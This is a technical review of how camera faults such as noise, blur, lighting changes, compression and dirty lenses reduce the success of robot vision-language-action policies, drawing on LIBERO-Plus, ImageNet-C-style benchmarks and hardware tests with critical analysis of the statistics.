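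Mains lighting complicates the choice of exposure time. On a 50 Hz supply many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second, so exposures that last a whole number of 10-millisecond cycles collect the same amount of light each time. Other exposures can give pictures that pulse or show horizontal bands. Cameras have a filter setting to prevent this, but it has to match the mains frequency. One of Cowling's two cameras was set to 60 Hz in a country with 50 Hz mains.

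Automatic white balance adjusts the colours of an image, as automatic exposure adjusts its brightness. A warm lamp gives a white plate an orange tint, which white balance is meant to remove by scaling the red, green and blue values separately. One simple method assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey. If red averages 120, green 100 and blue 80, the camera multiplies red by 0.83 and blue by 1.25, which also increases the noise in the blue values by 25 per cent. The assumption is wrong when one colour fills the view. As a wrist camera descends towards a red tablecloth, this method would remove the red from the cloth and tint a white cup blue-green. A policy that has learned to pick up "the red one" could then receive images in which the shade of red changes at each step of the reach.

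### Compression and transmission

A camera that takes 30 raw pictures a second, at 640 by 480 pixels and three bytes per pixel, produces nearly 28 megabytes of data a second. A robot with four such cameras produces about 110 megabytes a second. An ordinary USB 2.0 connection carries at most 60, so cameras often compress their pictures before sending them.

JPEG, the most common image compression method, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the rest. Strong compression makes the block edges visible and smears small features such as the rim of a cup. Before compression, many cameras smooth the picture to reduce noise and then sharpen it, which can erase texture and leave pale outlines around objects. Video compression saves more space by storing mainly the changes from one picture to the next, but a transmission error can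 then persist until the next complete picture arrives.

A poor connection can damage part of a picture or lose all of it. If a block goes missing, the receiving software may fill the gap from the surrounding pixels or put the wrong block there. If an entire picture goes missing, the policy may receive the previous one again, which may be sharp but is out of date. After three lost pictures in a row, it is a tenth of a second older than it should be, and a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second has travelled 5 centimetres in that time.

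### How researchers imitate these faults

Waiting for fog or a dirty lens is slow, and no two smears are alike. Researchers therefore usually take clean pictures and distort them with software. The model for much of this work is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created to test programs that recognise objects in photographs. It has 15 types of distortion in four groups:

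- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the photon noise described above) and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types has five severity levels, which makes 75 distortions. A program creates Gaussian noise by adding a random number to each pixel value, and motion blur by averaging neighbouring pixels along a line. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra type for each of the four groups, and Fu and colleagues applied the resulting 19 types to the camera images in LIBERO's Spatial suite. They left frosted glass out of the other suites because it took too long to compute at every step of a robot's task.

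Li and colleagues use 30 types in seven groups: blur, luminance (brightness), chrominance (colour), noise, compression, spatial changes to small areas, and others. They applied all 30 to each of 1,230 clean pictures, at a randomly chosen level from 1 to 5, and so obtained 36,900 distorted ones. Members of the same group had already defined 30 types for an earlier database, which Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment*, describe one by one. The types that the robot paper mentions by number match that list. Sorting examples from both collections by the stage they imitate shows where each has gaps:

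| Stage | ImageNet-C | The list of 30 types |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Brightness, contrast | Brightening, darkening, contrast |
| Air | Fog, snow | None |
| Lens | Defocus, frost, frosted glass | Lens blur |
| Sensor | Motion blur, zoom blur, Gaussian noise, shot noise | Motion blur, several kinds of noise |
| Camera processing | None | Colour shift, saturation, denoising, sharpening |
| Compression | JPEG, pixelation | JPEG, JPEG 2000, WebP |
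| Transmission | Impulse noise | Impulse noise; lost, swapped or repeated blocks |

The list of 30 distortions covers compression and transmission well because its designers started from the faults of communication systems. It omits fog, glare and dirt on the lens. This is a notable gap in a study of what prevents robots from working outside the laboratory, since a kitchen robot will probably have a greasy lens before it has an image with swapped blocks.

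Other researchers have filled some of the gaps. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues imitate water drops with blurred, half-transparent circles and scan-line faults with black lines over 20 or 50 per cent of the picture. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of programs that answer questions about damaged pictures, adds lens flare and a dirty lens with up to 283 specks, droplets and smears. It sorts its 16 types of damage by origin, but not always convincingly. For example, it classes Gaussian noise as environmental, though this noise arises in the sensor.

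Severity levels are also hard to compare between collections. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise in *CLEAR* has a standard deviation of about 0.07, 0.13 or 0.26, depending on the level, while Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues use a single value of 0.20. Li and colleagues set their levels so that all types of distortion at one level look equally bad to people, but those types can affect computer programs differently. When Li and colleagues tested image-recognition and image-description programs on the earlier database, pictures at the highest level scored 1.7 out of 5 on average with lens blur and 3.3 with one of the changes in colour saturation.

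### What software leaves out

Most of these programs work on a finished picture, without information about distances, lamps or the robot's speed. Real glare shifts as the camera moves, but an artificial flare stays where the program draws it. Artificial fog usually covers near and far objects alike. In ImageNet-C, for example, it is a random cloud pattern. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* shows that software with a depth value for every pixel can thicken fog with distance, blur near objects more than far ones and add new light sources to the scene.

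Motion blur is the clearest example of what spoils a robot's camera image. In hardware tests, *SGMR* (2026) added software blur to the main camera's picture and kept the blur's direction the same from one picture to the next. Real blur changes direction when the arm does and disappears when the arm stops. It also affects only what moves relative to the camera, while the usual software blurs the gripper, the cup and the table equally.

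Simulating distortions in software also separates faults that occur together in real cameras. The strongest darkening in *CLEAR* multiplies every pixel value by 0.19. This reduces signal and noise equally, so a picture with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 keeps that ratio, apart from rounding errors. If the sensor had instead received 0.19 times as much light, the ratio would have fallen to about 44, and the camera would probably have raised its gain or lengthened its exposure. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) criticizes artificial exposure changes on similar grounds, because they leave out the blur that a longer exposure causes. *CLEAR* has a test that combines three distortions, but it picks them at random, so darkness is no more likely to appear with noise than with a watermark.

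These omissions make some software tests too easy and others too hard. Darkness without noise is milder than real darkness, but constant blur over the whole picture is harsher than blur that comes and goes, and thick fog over a table is harsher than anything most robot arms will encounter. A robot's success rate could therefore fall more or less under software distortion than it would in a real kitchen.

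There is some evidence that software distortions are still informative. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, performed on artificial distortions and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad conditions. Averaged over all the artificial types, the results had a very strong positive correlation with those on ACDC. Software distortions can therefore help identify which of several models handles bad images best. But the correlation does not show that artificial and real distortions reduce performance equally. The models also only had to interpret images, whereas a robot acts on them and its movements affect the next image. If real motion blur makes an arm slow down, the next image will be sharper and may allow it to recover, but blur that software adds to every image remains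 however slowly the arm moves.

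## How much do distorted images reduce success in simulation?

In simulation, distorted images can leave a policy almost unaffected or make it fail every time. The drop in success depends on the type of distortion, the number of cameras and the policy's training data. Strong blur reduces success the most, while changes in lighting have little effect on recent models.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

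LIBERO tests policies in nearly the same simulated scenes as their training demonstrations, and several models now complete more than 95 per cent of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how much of that success survives when something changes. For each of seven kinds of change, they generated 500 variants of the tasks in each of LIBERO's four usual suites, or 2,000 in all:

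- Camera: the fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot: the arm starts in a different pose.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, floor or tabletop have a new texture.
- Blur and fog: software distorts the finished picture.
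- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object is in a different place.

Fei and colleagues call the blur and fog "sensor noise", which is misleading because their list contains four kinds of blur (from motion, poor focus, zooming and textured glass) but not the random pixel noise that a sensor produces in dim light.

They tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the changes in order from the least to the most harmful on average:

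| Model | Clean | Background | Language | Light | Layout | Blur and fog | Robot | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 37.2 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 30.6 | 57.9 |
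| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 24.8 | 66.4 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 63.9 | 17.6 | 41.1 | 4.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 36.7 | 58.3 |
| Average | 90.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 30.5 | 28.5 |

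π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional training by trial and error. With 2,000 attempts behind each rate for a changed condition, the margin of error is about 2 points at most.

On average, moving the camera lowers success by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose lowers it by 60. Image distortion (blur and fog) lowers it by 40, changes in light or layout by about 30 each, and new backgrounds by 23. This ranking depends on how strong the researchers made each change, and there is no common scale for comparing blur with a 45-degree swing of the camera. When someone bumps into a tripod, the camera usually turns by a few degrees and an engineer can put it back, but blur from a moving arm returns with every fast movement.

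### The value of a second camera

On the ordinary LIBERO test, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without its wrist camera, with a success rate of 95.3 per cent instead of 97.1. The camera matters much more when the images are distorted. Removing it lowers the success rate from 85.8 to 68.2 per cent under changed light, and from 76.7 to 51.4 per cent under blur and fog.

Part of the two-camera models' advantage comes from the design of the test. Fei and colleagues move only the fixed camera, so the wrist camera keeps its familiar view. For blur and fog, they say only that they distort "input images", so it is unclear whether the wrist image was equally distorted. If it stayed sharp, the scores of two-camera models would overstate how well these models cope with a fault that affects both cameras, such as steam.

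Fei and colleagues tested what the wrist camera contributes by replacing camera pictures with black frames. When both cameras were black, success fell almost to zero. When only the fixed camera was black, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts, so the wrist view alone is enough for many tasks. Fei and colleagues infer that the wrist camera protects policies from lighting changes because its close-up view changes less than the view of the whole scene. The test gives less support for this reason than for the protective effect itself, because it did not measure how much the lighting changed each picture.

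π0 doesn't fit the pattern. It did best of all ten models under blur and fog, with 79.4 per cent, but managed only 15.8 per cent with a moved camera, although it also receives several camera views. That low score may be unreliable. Fei and colleagues later removed the tasks that most models had solved, which left a final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, and π0 scored 13.8 per cent there with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a policy that also learns to predict future video, lists a rerun of π0 that reached 61.0 per cent. For blur and fog, the two runs agree closely, at 79.0 and 80.1 per cent. π0's tolerance of blur therefore has better support than its extreme sensitivity to viewpoint.

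### Memorised positions

A high success rate on LIBERO doesn't prove that a policy can find an object. Fei and colleagues tested the two kinds of layout change separately on π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA. Extra objects on the table made little difference, but success fell sharply when the target object was in a new place. They conclude that the models had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the objects.

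Tests with altered instructions support this. When told to put the butter in the basket, a model put the alphabet soup there, as it had learned to do in that scene. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite but much worse on long tasks.

LIBERO is probably a lenient test of image distortion because policies memorise the positions of objects. A policy that has learned where the soup is may still reach it with a blurred image. In a kitchen where the soup's position changes every day, the same blur could hide information that the policy needs. However, the policies do not simply replay a fixed movement, since they fail almost completely when the images are black.

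### Two changes at once

Outside the laboratory, faults often occur together. In a separate experiment with 2,000 trials, Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. The model succeeded in 82.1 per cent of attempts under changed light, 71.5 per cent under blur and fog, and 54.0 per cent under both. Multiplying the two separate rates gives 59 per cent, the success rate expected if the problems were independent, so the combination was slightly worse than that. Under blur and fog with a moved camera, the model succeeded in 36.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 41 per cent from the same calculation.

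These extra losses are modest, and most of the drop in success comes simply from having two faults. Even so, testing one fault at a time will make a robot look more reliable than it would be in a dim kitchen with a badly placed camera.

### Losses by type and severity

Fu and colleagues give a separate result for each type of distortion. They applied the ImageNet-C distortions at severity levels 3, 4 and 5. Among the existing models they tested was VLA-Adapter, which has only 0.5 billion parameters and skips the large-scale robot training that OpenVLA received. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on clean images and then averaged over all distortion types at level 5:

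| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0 → 14.7 | 69.6 → 2.7 | 74.0 → 16.3 | 55.5 → 7.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 → 72.1 | 98.4 → 52.8 | 96.8 → 70.3 | 94.4 → 40.3 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 → 62.4 | 99.4 → 76.4 | 97.2 → 64.2 | 92.0 → 47.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0 → 58.5 | 96.8 → 29.3 | 97.4 → 47.3 | 94.4 → 26.2 |

Every model's success rate fell in every suite, and all except OpenVLA did worst on long tasks. On these, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.0 per cent to 76.1 at level 3, 65.6 at level 4 and 47.7 at level 5. Performance also fell outside LIBERO. In CALVIN, another simulator, a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row, and VLA-Adapter's average fell from 4.14 completed tasks to 1.44 at level 5.

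The average of 47.7 per cent is a poor description of what happens to π0.5, because very few distortions produce a result anywhere near it. These are its success rates on long tasks, in per cent, from the most to the least harmful type at level 5:

| Distortion | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Zoom blur | 60.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
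| Motion blur | 62.4 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.4 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
| Impulse noise | 90.0 | 73.4 | 17.6 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 72.6 | 29.8 |
| Snow | 89.6 | 76.0 | 40.8 |
| Fog | 87.6 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| Pixelation | 93.6 | 83.4 | 55.8 |
| Frost | 47.6 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Contrast | 89.6 | 88.6 | 67.4 |
| Speckle noise | 87.0 | 83.6 | 79.0 |
| Elastic stretching | 95.0 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| JPEG compression | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
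| Spatter | 94.0 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 92.2 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Colour saturation | 92.8 | 92.2 | 94.0 |

The four kinds of blur cause 46 per cent of the total loss in success at level 5, and the four kinds of noise cause another 29 per cent. Without the blurs, the average success rate would be 61 per cent. Defocus already makes π0.5 fail nine times out of ten at level 3. Strong changes in brightness and saturation have no measurable effect.

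How much a distortion reduces success depends on both the task and the model. With zoom blur at level 5, π0.5 succeeds in 97.4 per cent of attempts in the Object suite but only 1.0 per cent on long tasks. The strongest contrast distortion reduces VLA-Adapter's success rate in the Object suite to zero, while π0.5 still succeeds in 96.0 per cent of attempts. A robot maker therefore can't assume that the distortions that are dangerous for one model are the same for another.

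A few of the results look like errors. In the Goal suite, π0.5 scores 8.2 per cent under the level 3 brightness change, but 97.2 per cent both on clean images and at level 4. If the true value is 98.2, the suite's average at level 3 rises from 87.2 to 92.2 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's results for shot noise at levels 4 and 5 are identical in the Spatial and Object suites, and in the Object suite they are far above its results for similar noise. Neither oddity affects the main finding about blur. Another table, with clean rates of 72.2, 96.0, 97.2 and 93.2 per cent, describes a weaker variant of the team's own model, so it does not show how existing models perform.

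### Newer models and their training data

A high score on LIBERO-Plus can mean that a policy handles unfamiliar conditions or that it was trained on similar ones. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes and images, using different settings from the test. On the final benchmark, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, and success under blur and fog rose from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent. Success with a changed starting pose for the arm, which the new demonstrations did not vary, rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

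Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, report strong results, apparently without such practice. Their model, MCF-Proto, describes each movement relative to a direction it predicts from the current image, rather than to fixed axes. They trained it on LIBERO's standard demonstrations and mention no training data from LIBERO-Plus. Its success rate was 98.3 per cent under changed light, 84.0 per cent under blur and fog, and 69.7 per cent with a moved camera. Its failure rate under changed light was 1.7 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT in 2025, but the improvement under blur and fog was smaller, from 23.3 to 16.0 per cent.

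Yang, Zhao and colleagues credit MCF-Proto's results to its new way of describing movements. This explanation is plausible for moved cameras and new starting poses, where the same action needs different numbers. It is less convincing for lighting and blur, because MCF-Proto also uses a newer vision-language model than the older policies in the comparison. Testing the same model with an ordinary action head on LIBERO-Plus would separate the two effects, but their comparison doesn't include such a test.

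The scores that *ΔWAM* lists for other models show uneven progress. π0.5 scores 96.9 per cent under changed lighting, 89.7 under blur and fog, and 75.4 with a moved camera. But two models from 2026, VLA-JEPA and HoloBrain0-GD, score only 65.8 and 66.9 per cent under blur and fog, less than OpenVLA-OFT scored a year earlier. Both complete about 97 per cent of LIBERO's unchanged tasks, so the standard test does not reveal this weakness.

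π0.5's 89.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the results from Fu and colleagues. In their tests, its average for Gaussian, motion and zoom blur and fog was about 58 per cent over levels 3 to 5 and all four suites. Even if it lost nothing at levels 1 and 2, the average over five equally common levels would be about 73 per cent. The two versions of π0.5 may have had different training, or one test may have left the wrist picture sharper. Until someone runs the same version through both tests, 89.7 per cent is weak evidence that π0.5 can handle strong blur.

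Results on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, which tests two-armed robots in clean and randomised scenes, also point to the importance of training data. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, trained a simple VLA on both kinds of scene, and it succeeded in 88.2 per cent of clean attempts and 88.3 per cent of randomised ones. π0.5, trained on the same mixture, still scored about 6 points lower in randomised scenes than in clean ones. Varied training data can therefore prevent a drop in success in randomised scenes, but it doesn't do so for every model.

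### RoboLab and large changes in light

OpenVLA's fall to 4.4 per cent under changed light seems to contradict Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, who describe policies as robust to lighting. RoboLab is a simulator with more realistic images than LIBERO. Its creators changed the colour of the light, added moving shadows and varied the brightness by a factor of 500, and they report success rates of 90 to 100 per cent. Their detailed results show that this range applies only to π0.5:

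| Lighting change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The disagreement mostly disappears when the same model is compared, because π0.5 also scores 96.9 per cent under changed light on LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA is older and relies on a single fixed camera. Training data probably matter too, because the policies in RoboLab learned from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on physical robots, which must contain far more variety in lighting than LIBERO's rendered scenes. A policy trained under many kinds of light is less likely to change its actions because of a new shadow.

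The RoboLab test was also easy, with two simple tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. On the full set of 120 tasks in normal light, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0 per cent of attempts and π0 in 5.0 per cent. π0's zeros are therefore weak evidence about the effect of lighting, especially as the team does not report a success rate for the two tasks in normal light. With 10 attempts per task, a drop from 100 to 90 per cent could be chance. The results are good evidence that lighting alone needn't stop a modern policy from doing an easy job, but RoboLab did not test blur or noise.

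It did test changes of viewpoint and layout, which did more harm. π0.5's success rate was 85.0 per cent when the external camera moved, 60.0 per cent when the wrist camera moved, and 62.5 per cent when objects were up to 30 centimetres from their usual places. LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera, which otherwise makes policies more robust, so its results do not show the effect of moving it.

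### What simulation cannot show

A simulator can compare policies under identical conditions, but its success rates do not necessarily predict those of physical robots. Yang, Dagli and colleagues found that RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a test on physical robots. This is encouraging, though two random rankings of four policies would match one time in 24. The comparison also concerned general ability, and a simulator that ranks policies correctly on clean images could still rank them incorrectly on images from a greasy lens.

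The limited range of simulated objects is another limitation. RoboLab uses rigid objects on a table and acknowledges that it doesn't fully capture cloth, cables or tasks that need precise control of force. A small error in position may be harmless when a gripper drops a banana into a bowl but ruin an attempt to plug in a cable. Blur could therefore reduce success more in tasks that these simulators leave out.

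These tests also don't measure how often each distortion occurs. Fu and colleagues give snow and defocus equal weight in their average, although an indoor robot will never encounter snow. Suppose π0.5 succeeds in 92 per cent of long tasks with clean images and in none with severe defocus. Its overall success rate would be 87 per cent if defocus affected one attempt in 20, but 46 per cent if a wrist camera were out of focus in half of all attempts. Only records from working robots can show which case is closer to the truth.

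## What happens when physical robots see distorted images?

Physical robots also fail more often when their camera images are distorted. In hardware tests, noise, a dirty lens and poor light have all greatly reduced the success rates of robot arms. The effect of dim light varies most, from no measurable drop to a drop of more than 60 percentage points, and camera exposure settings probably explain much of that difference.

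### Noise, blur and a dirty lens

Fu and colleagues followed their simulations with tests on the Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. They compared π0.5, VLA-Adapter and their own StableVLA, a version of VLA-Adapter with a new projector designed to filter out noise. All three learned four tasks from remote-controlled demonstrations: 1,000 of picking up and placing objects, 500 each of throwing a small basketball and pouring water, and 200 of packing a doll into a box and closing the lid.

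Each policy then made ten attempts per task in each setting. In some settings, software added Gaussian noise (severity levels 2 to 4) or defocus blur (levels 3 to 5) to the images before the policy received them. In others, the researchers put oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens. They left out the strongest noise because the existing policies had failed badly with it in preliminary tests.

On pick-and-place, π0.5's success rate fell from 100 per cent by 63 points under noise, 17 under blur, 10 under oil and 30 under the cover. Fu and colleagues report such drops for every task. Subtracting them from the clean rates gives the success that remained, in per cent:

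| Task | Policy | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil | Cover | Average of the four distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | π0.5 | 100 | 37 | 83 | 90 | 70 | 70.0 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 80 | 13 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 30.8 |
| | StableVLA | 80 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Throw basketball | π0.5 | 80 | 20 | 47 | 60 | 50 | 44.2 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 60 | 7 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 21.7 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 23 | 43 | 50 | 50 | 41.7 |
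| Pour water | π0.5 | 70 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40.0 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15.0 |
| | StableVLA | 40 | 17 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Pack doll | π0.5 | 80 | 17 | 47 | 50 | 40 | 38.3 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 50 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 20 | 18.3 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 43 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 45.8 |

StableVLA's success rate fell the least on every task, by 12 to 18 points on average, compared with 30 to 42 for π0.5. But π0.5 succeeded more often with distorted images on three of the four tasks. With oil or a cover on the lens, StableVLA beat π0.5 in only one of eight comparisons and tied in another. According to the paper's abstract, StableVLA surpasses π0.5 under both artificial and physical distortions, which is true of the drops but mostly not of the success rates. The paper's opening figure shows success rates of 50 per cent for StableVLA and 40 for π0.5 on the doll task, which matches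 the one comparison StableVLA won.

Drops in success rate are a poor way to compare policies whose success rates with clean images differ, because a weak policy has less to lose. When VLA-Adapter poured water with noisy images, its success rate fell by only 40 points, but that took it to zero. Someone choosing a robot would care about the success that remains. The comparison between StableVLA and VLA-Adapter is fairer, since their clean rates are equal on three tasks and close on the fourth. StableVLA kept about twice as much success over all tasks and distortions (44 per cent against 21), which is good evidence that the new projector helps.

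Noise did more harm than blur on the robot, the reverse of the simulated results. Averaged over the four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts with noise and 57 per cent with blur, even though the noise levels were lower. On LIBERO's long tasks, it had succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts with level 4 Gaussian noise and almost none with level 4 defocus. Demonstrations filmed with real cameras probably contain some blur, while a simulator renders sharp images, so training may have made the robot's policies more tolerant of blur. That would not explain why noise did more harm than in simulation. A policy that tolerates a severity level in a simulator may still fail at that level on a robot.

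Fu and colleagues describe the oil and the cover as obstructing "the camera lens", in the singular, so one or two of the three cameras may have stayed clear. If so, grease on all three would probably do more harm.

### How much ten attempts can show

With ten attempts per setting, π0.5's 10-point drop under oil on pick-and-place is a single failure. Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt. If a robot fails with probability q, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives:

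q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A robot that succeeds in all ten attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). Thirty successes in a row would lower the bound to just under 10 per cent, and about 300 would lower it to 1 per cent.

Comparing two short series is harder still. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For a fall from ten successes to six, that probability is 9 per cent, and for a fall from ten to five it is 3 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a policy that succeeds in all ten attempts with clean images must therefore fail at least five of ten with distorted images before the difference counts as evidence of harm. Neither the oil nor the cover reduced π0.5's successes on pick-and-place by that much.

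Combining the tasks and policies gives much stronger evidence. The three policies together completed 80 of 120 attempts with clean images, 59 with oil on the lens and 48 with the plastic cover. Success fell by about 18 percentage points with oil and 27 with the cover, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. Oil and plastic on a lens therefore reduce success, though the size of the effect on any one task is uncertain.

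Cowling demonstrated the problem by accident, running the same ten-attempt test of one policy twice, ten minutes apart and in similar light. The policy succeeded seven times in both runs, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten starting positions, about as many as chance would produce (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Cowling also calculated that a true fall in the success rate from 70 to 40 per cent would be statistically significant in only about 12 per cent of such comparisons.

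### A dim room with automatic exposure

The repeated run was part of a lighting study from November 2026. Cowling used the SO-101, a low-cost arm with one fixed camera and one wrist camera. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Four policies learned the task from the same 50 demonstrations: π0.5, a smaller VLA called SmolVLA, the ACT policy developed for ALOHA, and Diffusion Policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a series of movements.

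Each policy made ten attempts in normal light (an average of 519 lux) and ten in low light (45 lux), with the lamps off and the windows partly covered. The four policies together succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, and no policy's total changed by more than one. The 95 per cent interval for the overall change runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. Cowling puts the probability of an average loss of 20 points or more at about 2 per cent, and of 10 points or more at 19 per cent.

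This is weak evidence that the policies can cope with dark images, because both cameras' automatic exposure compensated for most of the lost light. The light in the room fell by 91 per cent, but the average brightness of the images fell by only 3 per cent for the fixed camera and 19 per cent for the wrist camera. Pixel values are not proportional to light, so Cowling converted them and found that the images represented about 7 and 38 per cent less light, respectively.

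Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, so the experiment could not prove that automatic exposure was responsible. All the normal-light attempts took place on one day and all the low-light attempts on the next, and the change in lighting also affected the colour and direction of the light. Cowling scored the attempts alone, knowing which condition each belonged to. SmolVLA succeeded only twice in normal light, so its score could not fall much further. The normal condition was also an imperfect baseline. Its light level matched the demonstrations, but colours in the fixed camera's images were 47 per cent more saturated than in training, while the low-light images matched the training colours closely.

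The result is still encouraging for someone installing a robot. With a cheap camera on its default type of exposure control, the arm worked about as well as before in a room with less than a tenth of the light, although it wasn't very good at the task to begin with.

### A dim room with locked exposure

A study from the same month did lock the camera settings and got very different results. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fixed the exposure time at 2.6 milliseconds and switched off automatic gain and white balance. Their robot, a Franka FR3 arm, had to put a cherry in a bowl, move a red beanbag, not a blue one, into a tray, and wipe a red mark off a whiteboard while leaving a green one. The policies learned each task from 40 demonstrations under ceiling lights. For the reduced-light test, the researchers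 worked at night and replaced the ceiling lights with two dimmer studio lamps at the sides.

Average image lightness fell by 27 per cent for the fixed camera and 35 per cent for the wrist camera. Each policy attempted each task ten times under each lighting condition, starting from the same ten arrangements of objects. The person who judged success did not know which policy was running.

| Policy | What it uses | Successes in normal light | Successes in reduced light |
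|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Ordinary camera images | 26 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Zero-DCE | Images brightened by software | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Stem-OB | Ordinary images, after training on altered ones | 25 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| DP3 | 3D points from a depth camera, without colour | 16 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| DP3-RGB | The same points with colour | 27 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| CARROT | Ordinary images, with a new encoder | 26 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

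In dim light, Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 87 to 23 per cent, far more than chance could explain. It generally moved towards the right object but failed to pick it up. DP3 was unaffected because its depth measurements hardly depend on visible light, but without colour information it could not tell the beanbags or the marks apart.

CARROT, the team's own policy, fell only from 87 to 73 per cent. It is a Diffusion Policy whose image encoder is equivariant to brightness, which means that a uniform change in brightness rearranges the encoder's features in a known order and leaves their values alone. The encoder first makes eight versions of each image. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each version is 0.25 further along than the previous one, and the values turn back when they reach either end. A pixel with a lightness of 0.5 therefore produces this series:

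0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25

If the whole image becomes darker by 0.25, the same pixel produces this one:

0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0

Both series contain the same values in the same circular order but start at different points. The encoder's layers preserve this order. At the end, the encoder keeps the largest of the eight feature values at each place in the image. This value is the same wherever the series starts, so the rest of the policy receives identical information from the bright image and the dark one.

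This is exact only for uniform shifts in steps of 0.25 that push no pixel past black or white. Two lamps at the sides of a table also move the shadows and don't darken every pixel equally. CARROT's 22 successes in reduced light are therefore better than the mathematics guarantees. Its loss of four successes in 30 is small enough to be due to chance.

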